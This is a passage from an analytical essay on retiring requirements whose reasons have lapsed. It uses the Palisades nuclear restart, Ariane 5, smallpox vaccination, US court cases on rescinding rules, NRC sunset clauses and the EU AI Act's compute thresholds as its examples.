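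A "permanent" shutdown was therefore a statement of the owner's intent, and the NRC could reverse its legal consequences. The condition for Level 2 is more dependable because spent fuel keeps cooling whatever the owner decides. Under the draft's timetable, the Palisades fuel would have reached Level 2 on 20 September 2023, eight days before Holtec asked to restart. But the reactor will produce new spent fuel once it runs again, so after its next closure the owner will have to wait another 16 months to reach Level 2.

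### What made restoration possible

In effect, the NRC had suspended the operating requirements at Palisades, although everyone called the shutdown permanent. The plant had kept its licence, which ran until 2031. The exemptions had not changed the regulations, which other plants were still following. Palisades also had a record of its own earlier conditions, so two of the main requests could largely reverse amendments made for the closure. Because the NRC had tied each exemption to the plant's status as a closed reactor, it could cancel the exemption without proving that granting it had been a mistake.

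The NRC still had to review each change, and it took 14 months to approve the last of the six requests. Restoration also requires a reactor that can still run. Under NRC rules, an owner that has certified the shutdown can begin major dismantling 90 days after submitting its decommissioning plans. If Holtec had cut up the reactor vessel in that first year, the old technical specifications would have described equipment that no longer existed.

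## Choosing between keeping, suspending and removing

Palisades could bring back its operating requirements because nobody had dismantled the reactor. Keeping that kind of option open costs money, and the original use may never return. An organisation that has lost the main reason for a requirement therefore has to weigh a yearly cost against a harm that may never happen.

### Comparing yearly costs

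Suppose a power company has to maintain warning sirens in the valley below its dam. It drains the reservoir because electricity has become cheap, but may refill it if prices rise. The law doesn't require the sirens to be working first. The sirens also give some warning of floods from heavy rain.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the sirens |
|---|---|---|
| c | Yearly cost of keeping the requirement | $40,000 |
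| h | Yearly harm it still prevents without the original use | $5,000 |
| q | Yearly chance that the use returns | 5% |
| r | Cost of restoring the requirement | $300,000 |
| d | Delay before it works again | Half a year |
| L | Average harm per year during that delay | $400,000 |

The company should keep the requirement if:

h + q(r + Ld) > c

The left side is the average yearly cost of doing without the sirens. The valley loses h every year, whereas r and Ld arise only if the company refills the reservoir, so the formula multiplies them by the chance of that happening. For the sirens, the left side is:

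5,000 + 0.05 × (300,000 + 400,000 × 0.5) = 30,000

This is less than $40,000, so removing the sirens is cheaper than keeping them. Removal is also cheaper over the whole wait for a refill. With a 5% chance of a refill each year, the average wait is 20 years, during which the sirens would cost $800,000. Without them, the valley would lose $100,000 over the 20 years, and the refill would then cost another $500,000. Keeping the sirens is cheaper if q, the yearly chance of a refill, is above 7%.

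Some uses can wait until the requirement works again. L then stands for the cost of waiting, such as lost electricity sales.

### What suspension changes

The company could instead suspend the requirement by switching off the sirens, leaving them on their poles and paying a technician $8,000 a year to test them. Suppose this cuts r to $50,000 and d to a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The valley still loses the flood warnings, so the average yearly cost is:

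8,000 + 5,000 + 0.05 × (50,000 + 400,000 × 0.1) = 17,500

Suspension is now the cheapest choice, and it stays the cheapest over a wide range of values for q.

| Yearly chance of a refill | Keep | Suspend | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000 | $13,900 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 | $17,500 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $22,000 | $55,000 |
| 40% | $40,000 | $49,000 | $205,000 |

With these figures, suspension costs least when q is between about 2% and 30%. The company therefore doesn't need to know whether the true chance is 4% or 15%, which helps because q is usually the hardest number to estimate. But the low values of r and d depend on the yearly tests. If the company stops paying the technician to do them, it may not discover until a refill that half the sirens have rusted.

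### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up costs without showing who bears them. At a 10% chance of a refill, removing the sirens costs an average of $55,000 a year, of which the company pays $30,000 and people in the valley bear $25,000. If the company can only keep or remove the sirens and counts only its own costs, it will remove them, which saves it $10,000 a year but raises the total cost by $15,000.

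Estimates of q are often little better than guesses, because a use that has just ended has no record of returning. The people who know most about whether it will return may also have a stake in the answer. Whatever brings the use back at one site may also bring it back at others. If high electricity prices lead twenty companies to refill their reservoirs in the same month, they will all need sirens at once, which will raise both r and d.

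The other values can change too. Suppliers close and experienced staff retire, so restoring a requirement usually becomes slower and more expensive. The formula also leaves out the one-off expense of removing a requirement and the risk of breaking something in the process. It uses the same unit for everything, so anyone who uses it to compare money with deaths has to put a price on a life.

Finally, c has to include any harm the requirement causes, which is easy to miss when the harm is a small chance of a disaster.

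### Ariane 5's unnecessary alignment

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that the rocket did not need after lift-off.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, an alignment function calculates which way is down and which way is north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, the system entered flight mode 9 seconds before lift-off, and the function kept running for 50 seconds after that. This allowed controllers to stop the countdown in the last few seconds and restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more, so they could still use a short launch window. They did this once, in 1989.

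Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence, so it didn't need this feature. The project kept it so that Ariane 5 could share software with Ariane 4. The board presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change something that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity that was too large for the 16-bit format the software used. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same software, did the same a fraction of a second later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

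The formula also applies to the requirement to keep aligning after lift-off, although that requirement had protected a launch schedule rather than people. On Ariane 5, h was zero and q was close to zero, because the countdown no longer worked in the way that had made the feature useful. Any drawback to keeping the function was therefore a reason to remove it. The project had a reason to hesitate, since a separate version of the software would have needed its own testing and might have introduced new errors. But keeping the function used a little processor time and, far more seriously, created a chance of losing the rocket.

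The missing overflow protection was a separate mistake. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal velocity variable that later failed, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but it built up five times faster on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, and nobody tested the system against that trajectory.

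The project had therefore kept a function that no longer had a purpose and omitted a safeguard because of an assumption that no longer held. Stopping the alignment at lift-off would have been enough to prevent this failure, and suitable protection for the variable could also have been enough. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended switching off the function immediately after lift-off and, separately, checking all the assumptions in the flight software about the values it would receive. A review that looked only for unnecessary functions might have missed similar errors in code that the rocket needed.

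### Rules whose reason nobody knows

The case for leaving old rules alone is stronger than the Ariane decision suggests. A rule may prevent a harm so completely that nobody remembers the harm. People who want to remove the rule can find its cost, c, in a budget, but the harm it prevents, h, may not appear in any record, as with the lead compound in the bakery's wall coating. On this argument, nobody should remove a rule until they know why it exists.

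This justifies investigating a rule, but not keeping it forever if the investigation finds nothing. Some rules never had a sound reason, like the fissile limit that began as a forecast. Reviewers could never remove such rules if they first had to find a sound reason for them.

The argument also wouldn't have justified the decision on Ariane 5, because the original reason for the alignment feature was known and did not apply. The software's good record came from flights on Ariane 4's trajectory, so using the same code on a new rocket was a change. The board objected to the programme's wider habit of treating software as correct until it was shown to be at fault. It preferred to assume that software was faulty until accepted methods could show it was correct.

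The board's presumption should not apply to every old safety rule, because removing a rule can also cause an accident. A better approach is to search the records, ask the people who work with the rule, and then consider what the first signs of trouble would be without it. If those signs would be early and mild, the organisation can suspend the rule and watch for them. If the first sign might be a fatal accident, the organisation should keep the rule while it looks for stronger evidence, unless the rule is causing serious harm.

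### Ashtrays on smoke-free aircraft

American rules still require ashtrays at the lavatories of airliners on which nobody may smoke. As of 16 July 2026, *§ 25.853 Compartment interiors* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, bans smoking in lavatories but requires an ashtray on or near the entry side of each lavatory door, "regardless of whether smoking is allowed in any other part of the airplane". One ashtray can serve several lavatories if people can easily see it from the cabin side of each door.

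The usual explanation is that somebody may smoke anyway. CNNMoney (2017) says there still needs to be a safe place to put out a cigarette. A Cathay Pacific cabin attendant told Time the same and said she caught somebody smoking about every six months. The danger is that a smoker will drop the cigarette into a waste bin full of paper tissues. As a reason for caution, Time cites a 1973 flight on which 123 people died.

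The official record supports this explanation but does not quite state it. In a rule on cabin fire protection, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes an earlier order that required ashtrays near lavatory entrances. The same order required no-smoking signs on the doors, announcements telling passengers not to smoke in lavatories, and waste bins that could contain a fire. The ashtrays were therefore a fire precaution, although the FAA does not say in the rule who it expected to use them.

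An older version of the FAA regulation already required both ashtrays and "No Smoking" signs at lavatory doors when passengers could still smoke elsewhere on some aircraft, so the ashtrays were never meant for permitted smoking in the lavatory. They may have been partly for passengers who arrived at the door with a lit cigarette from the smoking section. That reason disappeared when airlines banned smoking throughout the cabin, but an ashtray can still help a crew member who catches somebody smoking and needs to put out the cigarette.

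This makes h small but greater than zero. One attendant's experience doesn't show how often people smoke on aircraft, and the fire-resistant bin probably provides more protection than the ashtray. But an ashtray costs very little to keep, and a fire in flight can kill everyone on board. Keeping the ashtrays is therefore reasonable even if q is zero and airlines never allow smoking again.

### Routine smallpox vaccination

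The United States relied much more on measurement when it decided to end routine smallpox vaccination. The country's last case was in 1949, but most states still required children to be vaccinated before starting school. The vaccine contained vaccinia, a live virus related to smallpox, and occasionally caused severe illness or death.

Lane, Ruben and colleagues (1969), in *Complications of smallpox vaccination, 1968*, counted 572 people with confirmed complications in a single year, nine of whom died. A fifth of the 572 had caught vaccinia from someone else rather than from a vaccination. These figures were probably too low, since a more active survey of ten states found five times as many complications as routine reporting did (Breman 2021, *Smallpox*).

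Two doctors at the National Communicable Disease Center, Lane and Millar, argued for ending routine smallpox vaccination. A 1970 Washington Post column, *'Eradication' of Smallpox Shouldn't End Containment*, opposed them but reported their calculation. Lane and Millar estimated about one death per million vaccinations, or about 210 deaths between 1970 and 2000, and thought an imported case was unlikely to cause as many as 210 infections.

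Both sides of this comparison are measured in deaths, so nobody has to put a price on a life. The vaccine would kill about seven people a year, so c was at least seven deaths. With no smallpox in the country, h was zero. Routine vaccination was therefore worth keeping only if it would prevent an average of more than seven smallpox deaths a year.

In April 1972, the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (1972) reported 140 cases and 20 deaths so far in a smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia. The United States would have needed an outbreak that deadly about every three years to match the deaths caused by the vaccine, but it had gone more than 20 years without an imported case.

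The column's main objection was that L would not stay the same. If the country stopped vaccinating children, it would build up a large population of unprotected adults, in whom smallpox tends to be severe. An outbreak in 2000 could therefore be much worse than one in 1972. The column also pointed out that none of the nine deaths in 1968 followed a first vaccination at age one, the practice Lane and Millar wanted to end. It suggested reducing the harm instead, by not vaccinating children with eczema or immune disorders and developing safer vaccines. Breman agrees that screening could have reduced the complications.

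These are good reasons to doubt the figure of seven deaths, and screening might have lowered it considerably. But the vaccine would still have caused some harm every year, while the campaign to eradicate smallpox was steadily reducing the chance of an imported case. The country also still had a defence after stopping, because health workers could isolate each patient and vaccinate the people around them. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) cites evidence that vaccination within three days of exposure can prevent smallpox or make it much less severe.

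The Public Health Service recommended ending routine vaccination in September 1971, when smallpox was still spreading in East Africa and the Indian subcontinent. Rich notes in *The discontinuation of routine smallpox vaccination in the United States, 1960-1976* that the Service's reasons were almost identical to those in a medical journal editorial more than six years earlier. At seven deaths a year from vaccination, a six-year delay would have meant about 40 deaths, although the risk of importation was also higher at the start of that period. Many doctors had resisted the change. When the virologist Henry Kempe proposed it in 1965, a colleague accused him of deliberately opening Pandora's box.

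Lane and Millar acknowledged a risk that the formula leaves out. If health agencies cast doubt on one vaccine, people might start to question the others. The agencies tried to prevent this by stressing that smallpox was a special case.

### What the government kept in reserve

By January 1976, no state required smallpox vaccination for school. The government withdrew other parts of the programme more slowly. ACIP (2001), the federal advisory committee on vaccines, reports that routine vaccination of health workers ended in 1976, the supply of vaccine to civilians in 1983 and military vaccination in 1990. The government kept 15 million doses in storage from 1982, and a laboratory in Atlanta kept live smallpox virus, which researchers could use to develop new vaccines and drugs.

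In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that smallpox vaccination would resume for the armed forces and for civilian volunteers. The disease had not returned. The government feared that hostile states might have the virus, although it said it had no information that an attack was imminent. The 1971 decision had considered the chance that smallpox would arrive from a country where it was still spreading. By 2002 it was not spreading anywhere, and the remaining risk was a deliberate or accidental release, whose likelihood nobody could estimate from past cases.

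The reserve made the restart much easier. A trial showed that the stored vaccine still worked after fivefold dilution, which would turn 15 million doses into 75 million. But the liquid used to mix it had changed, so regulators had to license the vaccine again, and only 6.7 million doses were licensed when civilian vaccination began. The government also ordered about 209 million doses of new vaccine, but it could not quickly buy clinical experience. Most practising doctors had never seen a case of smallpox and might confuse it with chickenpox.

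Restarting vaccination to protect against an attack that never came also brought back some of the vaccine's harm. Breman reports that 37 of more than 400,000 military recruits developed heart inflammation or an irregular heartbeat after vaccination.

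## Who may retire a requirement and what they must show

The power to retire a requirement usually belongs to whoever imposed it. The Public Health Service, for example, could only recommend an end to routine smallpox vaccination, and each state then had to change its own rules. The body that imposed a requirement may know it well, but it may also be under pressure from the companies it regulates or reluctant to reopen old work. In the United States, courts can therefore make an agency explain why it is removing a rule, and sometimes why it is keeping one whose original reason no longer applies.

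### Reasons for removing a rule

The leading American case on removing a safety requirement concerns Standard 208, which has required seatbelts in all new cars since the 1960s. Too few people wore them, so in 1977 the Department of Transportation also required passive restraints, which protect people without any action by them. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which attach to the door and close around the occupant. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

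In 1977 NHTSA expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, most of which people could easily detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer reliably predict that the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, would raise belt use by even 5 percentage points. It also feared that an expensive, ineffective rule would turn the public against safety regulation, so it rescinded the requirement.

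NHTSA's assumption about what manufacturers would install had proved wrong, but people were still dying in crashes. Like the flame grade in the warehouse, the requirement had therefore become insufficient rather than unnecessary, and an insufficient requirement normally needs strengthening.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983) rejected NHTSA's rescission on similar grounds. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, an option it had not discussed. NHTSA still believed that airbags worked, so its doubts about detachable belts justified, at most, an amendment to stop manufacturers from relying on those belts to comply. Its lawyers offered reasons in court, but judges assess an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time.

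The Court also found, by five votes to four, that NHTSA had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. In surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, belt use was 84% with automatic belts and 34% with manual ones. NHTSA replied that Rabbit buyers were unusual and that the cars had an ignition interlock, which stops the car from starting until the belt is connected. General Motors had removed the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes, where use was still 70% with automatic belts and 31% with manual ones. The Court left NHTSA to decide how far these surveys applied to other cars, but objected that the agency had ignored inertia. Unlike a manual belt, which a driver has to fasten on every trip, an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so occasional users might wear their belts much more often.

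The four dissenters thought NHTSA's explanation of this point was adequate. Justice Rehnquist added that a newly elected administration may reassess the costs and benefits of a rule within the limits set by Congress. This is a fair point about matters on which voters can disagree, such as how much weight to give to cost or public resistance, but an election doesn't change facts such as how many people detach their belts.

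Under the Court's general rule, an agency that rescinds a regulation must give a "reasoned analysis" and explain more than it would have to if it had never adopted one. It may rescind a regulation because it seriously doubts that the regulation works, if the evidence supports that doubt. Normally, it must also explain why it isn't looking for more evidence first. The Court added that changed circumstances are no more likely to justify removing a regulation than revising or extending it.

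Suspending a requirement needs less justification than rescinding it. In two footnotes, the Court said that NHTSA could have suspended or delayed the requirement while it studied an airbag rule, and that the agency had enough justification to suspend the requirement but not to rescind it. This makes sense because an agency can lift a suspension if its doubts prove wrong. However, cars sold during a suspension would have stayed on the road for years without passive restraints.

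The Justice Department later told the Supreme Court that the Secretary of Transportation had again required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. That start date was five years after the original deadline for large cars.

### Reasons for keeping a rule

An agency that leaves an old rule alone can usually avoid this kind of scrutiny. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, has made an exception for rules that have lost their factual basis.

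The exception began with cable television. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed rules on which broadcasts cable companies could carry. It then changed parts of them to match a deal between broadcasters, cable companies and copyright owners, because it expected the deal to help Congress pass a new copyright law. Congress passed the law in October 1976. Six weeks later, the FCC refused a request from Henry Geller, a Washington resident, to reconsider the rules. It said it was not prepared to call the rules contrary to the public interest and that his petition contained no evidence to help it decide.

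In *Henry Geller v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit ruled that Geller had missed by years the 60-day deadline for arguing that the FCC should never have adopted the rules. But he could still challenge the FCC's refusal to reconsider them, because their stated purpose had been fulfilled only when the copyright law passed. That justification had "long since evaporated", and the FCC had never found another, so the court ordered it to determine whether the rules still served the public interest.

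The court left the rules in place because they might have served another purpose, like the batch numbers on the bakery's coating tins. The FCC later decided to rescind rules on syndicated programmes and distant broadcasts that had been in force since 1972, and broadcasters challenged that decision in *Malrite of New York v. Federal Communications Commission*.

Losing the premise behind a rule can also be a reason to make the rule stricter. Some trainers of Tennessee walking horses fasten chains around the horses' front legs because the pain makes the horses lift their feet higher. Congress banned showing horses injured this way. The Department of Agriculture prohibited any device that could reasonably be expected to make a horse sore, but its specific ban covered only chains above eight or ten ounces, depending on the horse's age. Early tests had suggested that lighter chains were harmless.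 The department then commissioned a study at Auburn University, which found that ten-ounce chains caused bleeding and eight-ounce chains caused raw wounds on horses with scars. The study found no harm from chains of six ounces or less.

The department drafted a complete ban in 1982 but held it back to see whether the industry would regulate itself. Two years later, an official admitted that the weight limits appeared inconsistent with both the law and the research. When an animal welfare group sued, the department defended its inaction in two sentences, stating that an official had reviewed the studies and believed the current rules were the most effective.

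This did not satisfy the D.C. Circuit in *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Richard E. Lyng* (1987). Courts very rarely overturn a refusal to start a new rule, but the judges said they look more closely when a petition to change a rule rests on "a radical change in its factual premises". They sent the case back for a better explanation rather than ordering a new rule, and the department again refused to make one.

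The court went further in two Bechtel v. FCC decisions. When several applicants wanted the same broadcasting licence, the FCC favoured owners who promised to help manage the station, on the theory that they would run it better. Susan Bechtel, an applicant who had made no such promise, argued that this theory no longer made sense, partly because a winner could soon sell the station. In 1992 the court told the FCC to answer her argument. In 1993 it found the answer inadequate and struck down the preference because, after 28 years, the FCC had no evidence of any of the promised benefits.

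An agency that keeps a rule after the reason for it no longer holds may therefore need evidence as well as an explanation. But none of these three rules protected people from injury, and a court might accept weaker evidence for an old safety rule if removing it could kill someone, particularly if the rule works so well that there are few accidents to count.

These cases also depend on an outsider who notices that the premise has failed and is willing to sue. Geller filed his petition in 1974 and in 1979 won only a new review of the rules. An agency could do the same review much sooner if it monitored its own assumptions, as Leveson recommends.

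### Reviews on a timetable

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years. ISO's national members say whether they use the standard and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. If fewer than five countries use it, the responsible committee should normally withdraw it.

A count of users is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the reason for a standard still holds. A country may keep using a standard simply because its regulations mention it. A standard for rare but dangerous equipment may have few users and still protect them. Asking about use is therefore a better way to find abandoned standards than mistaken ones, which members have to find by looking at the technical content.

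The US Department of Defense can mark a specification that is out of date but still needed as "inactive for new design". Engineers should not use it in new equipment but can still use it to buy replacement parts for old equipment. If the department withdrew the specification completely, a mechanic might no longer be able to order a connector that fits a 40-year-old aircraft.

This approach narrows a requirement based on the product's design date. It works well when old and new products need different things, as with the connector. It would be a poor fix for a requirement that had always been too weak, because everyone using old equipment would still be exposed to the danger.

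### Ending a rule on a set date

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. In April 2025, Executive Order 14270 directed several agencies to add such clauses to their energy regulations. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the order covered regulations issued under three nuclear laws but exempted "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute". The NRC (2025) read this exemption as covering its requirements for licence holders and applicants, and concluded that the order did not apply to the vast majority of its regulations.

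The NRC nevertheless chose a group of regulations that it considered outdated, unused or duplicated elsewhere. They included:

- hearing procedures that nobody had ever used, and others last used in the 1970s
- rules for drug-testing laboratories run by licence holders, which had all switched to outside laboratories
- rules for certifying gaseous diffusion plants, an obsolete way of enriching uranium
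- record-keeping rules that repeated a more general rule

Under the December 2025 rule, these regulations expire on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends them. Before extending a regulation, the NRC must invite the public to comment on its costs and benefits. Each extension can last up to five years, and the NRC can extend a regulation as many times as it thinks appropriate.

The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reports that all future NRC regulations will have an end date within five years, but the actual provision excludes regulations that a statute requires and those that belong to a permitting regime. It therefore may not affect most new safety requirements for reactors.

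A sunset clause changes what happens if nobody does anything.

| Procedure | Who has to make the case | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a rule, after State Farm | The agency that wants to remove it | The rule stays |
| Asking for a review, after Geller | The petitioner shows that a premise has gone, and then the agency has to respond | The rule stays |
| Seeking an exemption under the underlying-purpose test | The owner who wants it | The rule stays |
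| Conditional sunset date | Whoever wants to keep the rule | The rule ends |

For most of the regulations on the NRC's list, this reversal is reasonable. The agency had already found that nobody used them, and the year's notice gives anyone who disagrees a chance to object. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* explains that the NRC held back one item on the list after receiving objections.

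### The aircraft impact rule

That item was a 2009 rule that requires applicants for new reactors to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant. It is meant to make designers include protection that depends less on what operators do after a crash. At the time, the NRC described the rule as an improvement beyond the legal minimum of "adequate protection". The agency estimated the rule's costs but did not quantify its benefits.

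The NRC had used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, under which the sunset dates would take effect unless it received significant objections by 2 January 2026. Three private citizens, two state agencies and an academic organisation sent such objections about the aircraft rule, and the NRC (2026) withdrew that part on 8 January. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), published on 8 April, answered the objections and still gave the aircraft rule an end date of 8 April 2027.

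The NRC's main argument is that other rules now cover the same hazard. One requires plants to prepare for fires and explosions that destroy large areas of the site, including those caused by an aircraft. But objectors pointed out that this rule covers the response to damage, while the aircraft rule makes designers consider the impact before anyone builds the plant. The NRC agreed that the two have "slightly different objectives", so the response rule does not replace the aircraft rule.

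The NRC also relied on Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that requires a broad assessment of risks. Objectors replied that Part 53 was only a proposal when the NRC first cited it. Part 53 is now final, and the NRC left the aircraft requirement out of it, partly for the same reasons it gives for ending the 2009 rule. The omission shows that the agency has been consistent, but it is not independent evidence that the requirement is unnecessary.

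The NRC also said that several assumptions behind its 2009 cost estimate had changed. It had thought new applications were unlikely for the next 20 years, but it has since received several. More applications increase both the total cost of the rule and the number of reactors it protects, so they are not evidence that the rule is less worthwhile for each reactor.

The 2009 estimate also assumed large reactors with strong containment buildings, which would resist an aircraft impact without much extra work. Some newer designs may not need such a strong building to handle other accidents, so protecting them from aircraft could cost much more. But a reactor with a weaker building may also gain more from the protection. The NRC acknowledges that these designs may have less inherent protection, but says that their smaller size and passive safety features at least partly make up for it. Whether this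 is enough depends on the design, and the 2009 rule requires applicants to assess that.

The NRC gives a stronger reason when it says that better aviation security has made a deliberate crash less likely. If so, that reduces the benefit of the rule for every reactor without reducing its cost. But the NRC does not estimate the size of the change. It agreed with objectors that it must complete a full analysis of costs and benefits before removing the rule.

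### Whether a date tracks a reason

The end date for the aircraft rule is unrelated to any of these arguments. The executive order called for a date one year after the sunset clause took effect. If nobody had objected, the rule would have been due to end on 8 January 2027. The extra three months reflect only the time the NRC took to reply.

An expiry date works better when the hazard declines on a predictable timetable, as it does when spent fuel cools in a closed reactor's pool. It can also suit a temporary rule, such as a speed limit during roadworks, as long as somebody extends the rule if the work runs late. Most reasons for a rule don't expire so predictably. The assumption behind a rule might fail the week after an agency renews the rule for five years, or still be true when the rule ends.

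Supporters of sunset clauses can accept this and say that the date only forces a review. The NRC argues that nuclear technology is changing quickly and that regular reviews will help its rules keep up. Its own list supports the idea that agencies neglect this work, since the NRC had kept some procedures for decades without anyone using them. Removing a useless rule takes staff time and brings little credit, so an agency without a deadline may never do it. Geller's experience suggests that an agency may not even want to check whether a rule is still needed.

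The main objection is that a useful rule can end because nobody had time to defend it. Suppose an agency has 200 rules and must review each one every five years, which means 40 reviews a year. If its staff can do only 25 properly, 15 rules a year will either lapse or be renewed without a proper review. The people a rule protects may not know it exists, while the companies that pay to comply with it usually do. Six submissions were enough to delay the change to the aircraft rule, but an equally useful rule might attract none.

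An end date can also affect behaviour before it arrives. A company designing a reactor in 2026 might postpone its aircraft assessment, hoping the rule will lapse. If the NRC then extends the rule, the company may have to change a nearly finished design, which costs more than considering aircraft at the start.

The NRC has promised a full analysis, but the aircraft rule could still lapse by accident. Under the new clause, the rule ends on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it, even if the analysis isn't finished. Opponents could then argue that the agency had rescinded a rule without the reasoned analysis that State Farm requires. The NRC could point to the reasons it gave in April 2026, but it called the sunset clause an "administrative activity" and prepared no regulatory analysis for it.

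It would be safer to use automatic expiry only for rules an agency has already found unused, and to give other safety rules a review date like ISO's, which leaves them in force until somebody decides otherwise. A review date puts less pressure on the agency to finish its review, so a legislature might also require it to publish a list of overdue reviews.

### Tests for overall protection

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for retiring requirements instead of a date. It lists uses of AI it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and imposes duties on the companies that supply or use systems for them. Under Article 7, the European Commission can remove a use from the list through a detailed measure called a delegated act. The use must no longer pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and removing it must not lower the overall level of protection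 under EU law.

Both conditions are needed because a use may look safe only because the duties apply. Suppose software for screening job applicants rarely discriminates, because suppliers have to test it before selling it. The Commission might see few complaints and conclude that the risk has gone. The condition about overall protection requires it to consider what suppliers would do if they no longer had to test.

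The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added a similar test for duties that overlap with other laws. It applies to high-risk AI in products that have separate EU safety rules. The Commission can limit a specific duty under the Act if the product's rules give equivalent or better protection and limiting the duty does not reduce the overall protection that the Act provides. According to the preamble, this should reduce duplication and make compliance easier.

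Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to control the doors of a lift, and the rules for lifts require fault records as detailed as those under the AI Act. The Commission could limit the Act's record-keeping duty for these lifts but keep its human oversight duty. This would be more precise than exempting lifts altogether. The manufacturer can't decide for itself that the duties overlap, because the Commission has to specify the systems, the duties and the conditions. The Commission must adopt these measures by 2 August 2027.

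Here too, applying the condition about overall protection can reveal a problem that comparing individual duties would miss. A yearly lift inspection might be a good substitute for any one of three duties under the AI Act, but if the Commission used it to replace all three, one careless inspector could undo the protection they were meant to provide. The hospital pump had a similar weakness once patients took it home.

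The NRC's aircraft rule would have difficulty passing this test, because the agency would have to show that plans for responding to a crash protect people as well as a design that resists one. Under American law, the agency can drop a safeguard that costs too much if the remaining rules still give adequate protection. Over time, an agency could remove many useful safeguards this way, because no single removal would take the plant below adequate protection.

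The European test prevents this, but it does not explicitly allow for cost. A duty that costs millions and prevents one minor injury a decade still adds something to overall protection. The word "overall" may allow some trade-offs, such as a company replacing the duty with a cheaper safeguard that prevents more injuries. But neither provision includes a method for adding up different kinds of protection, so the Commission would have to judge whether better physical safety can make up for a small loss of privacy.

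## AI rules triggered by training compute

The EU's list of high-risk uses only works for AI systems with an identifiable purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, might both write software and answer medical questions. Lawmakers therefore based duties for the most powerful of these models on training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

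Developers can estimate it from the model's design. For the type of model behind most chatbots, a good approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it learns from. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, whose training compute is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

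Developers can also calculate training compute by multiplying the running time of their chips by the speed at which the chips worked. Another model in the Commission's examples has 1 billion parameters but took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This smaller model used almost nine times as much compute as the larger one, so the figure measures the work of training rather than the size of the model.

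### What the choice of compute assumes

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for basing rules on training compute. Compute tends to rise with capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold directs the rules at the companies with the most money.

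These reasons rest on three assumptions that can fail separately.

| Assumption | What it supports | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| More compute means more capability | Using a number of operations to find powerful models | Methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations |
| Training fixes a model's capability | Deciding before release which models need scrutiny | Improvements that users or other companies make later |
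| Only a few firms can reach the level | Demanding duties and a small regulator | Cheaper computing, or more firms with large budgets |

### The European rule

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission's consolidated text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

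The compute threshold determines which models these duties apply to, but the duties exist because someone who steals a dangerous model can misuse it, however much compute was used to train it. If compute becomes a poor guide to which models are dangerous, regulators need a better way to choose models, but the dangerous ones should still be secured.

The EU's AI Office is already developing providers' duties separately from the compute threshold that triggers them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. This work could change how providers evaluate their models without changing which providers must evaluate them.

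According to the Act's preamble, as Hannes Snellman reproduces it, a provider has two weeks to notify the AI Office after its model meets the threshold or after it learns that the model will. The provider can contest the presumption at the same time. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider's evidence has to concern the model's capabilities. A promise to sell the model only to accountants would presumably fail, because it would not change what the model can do.

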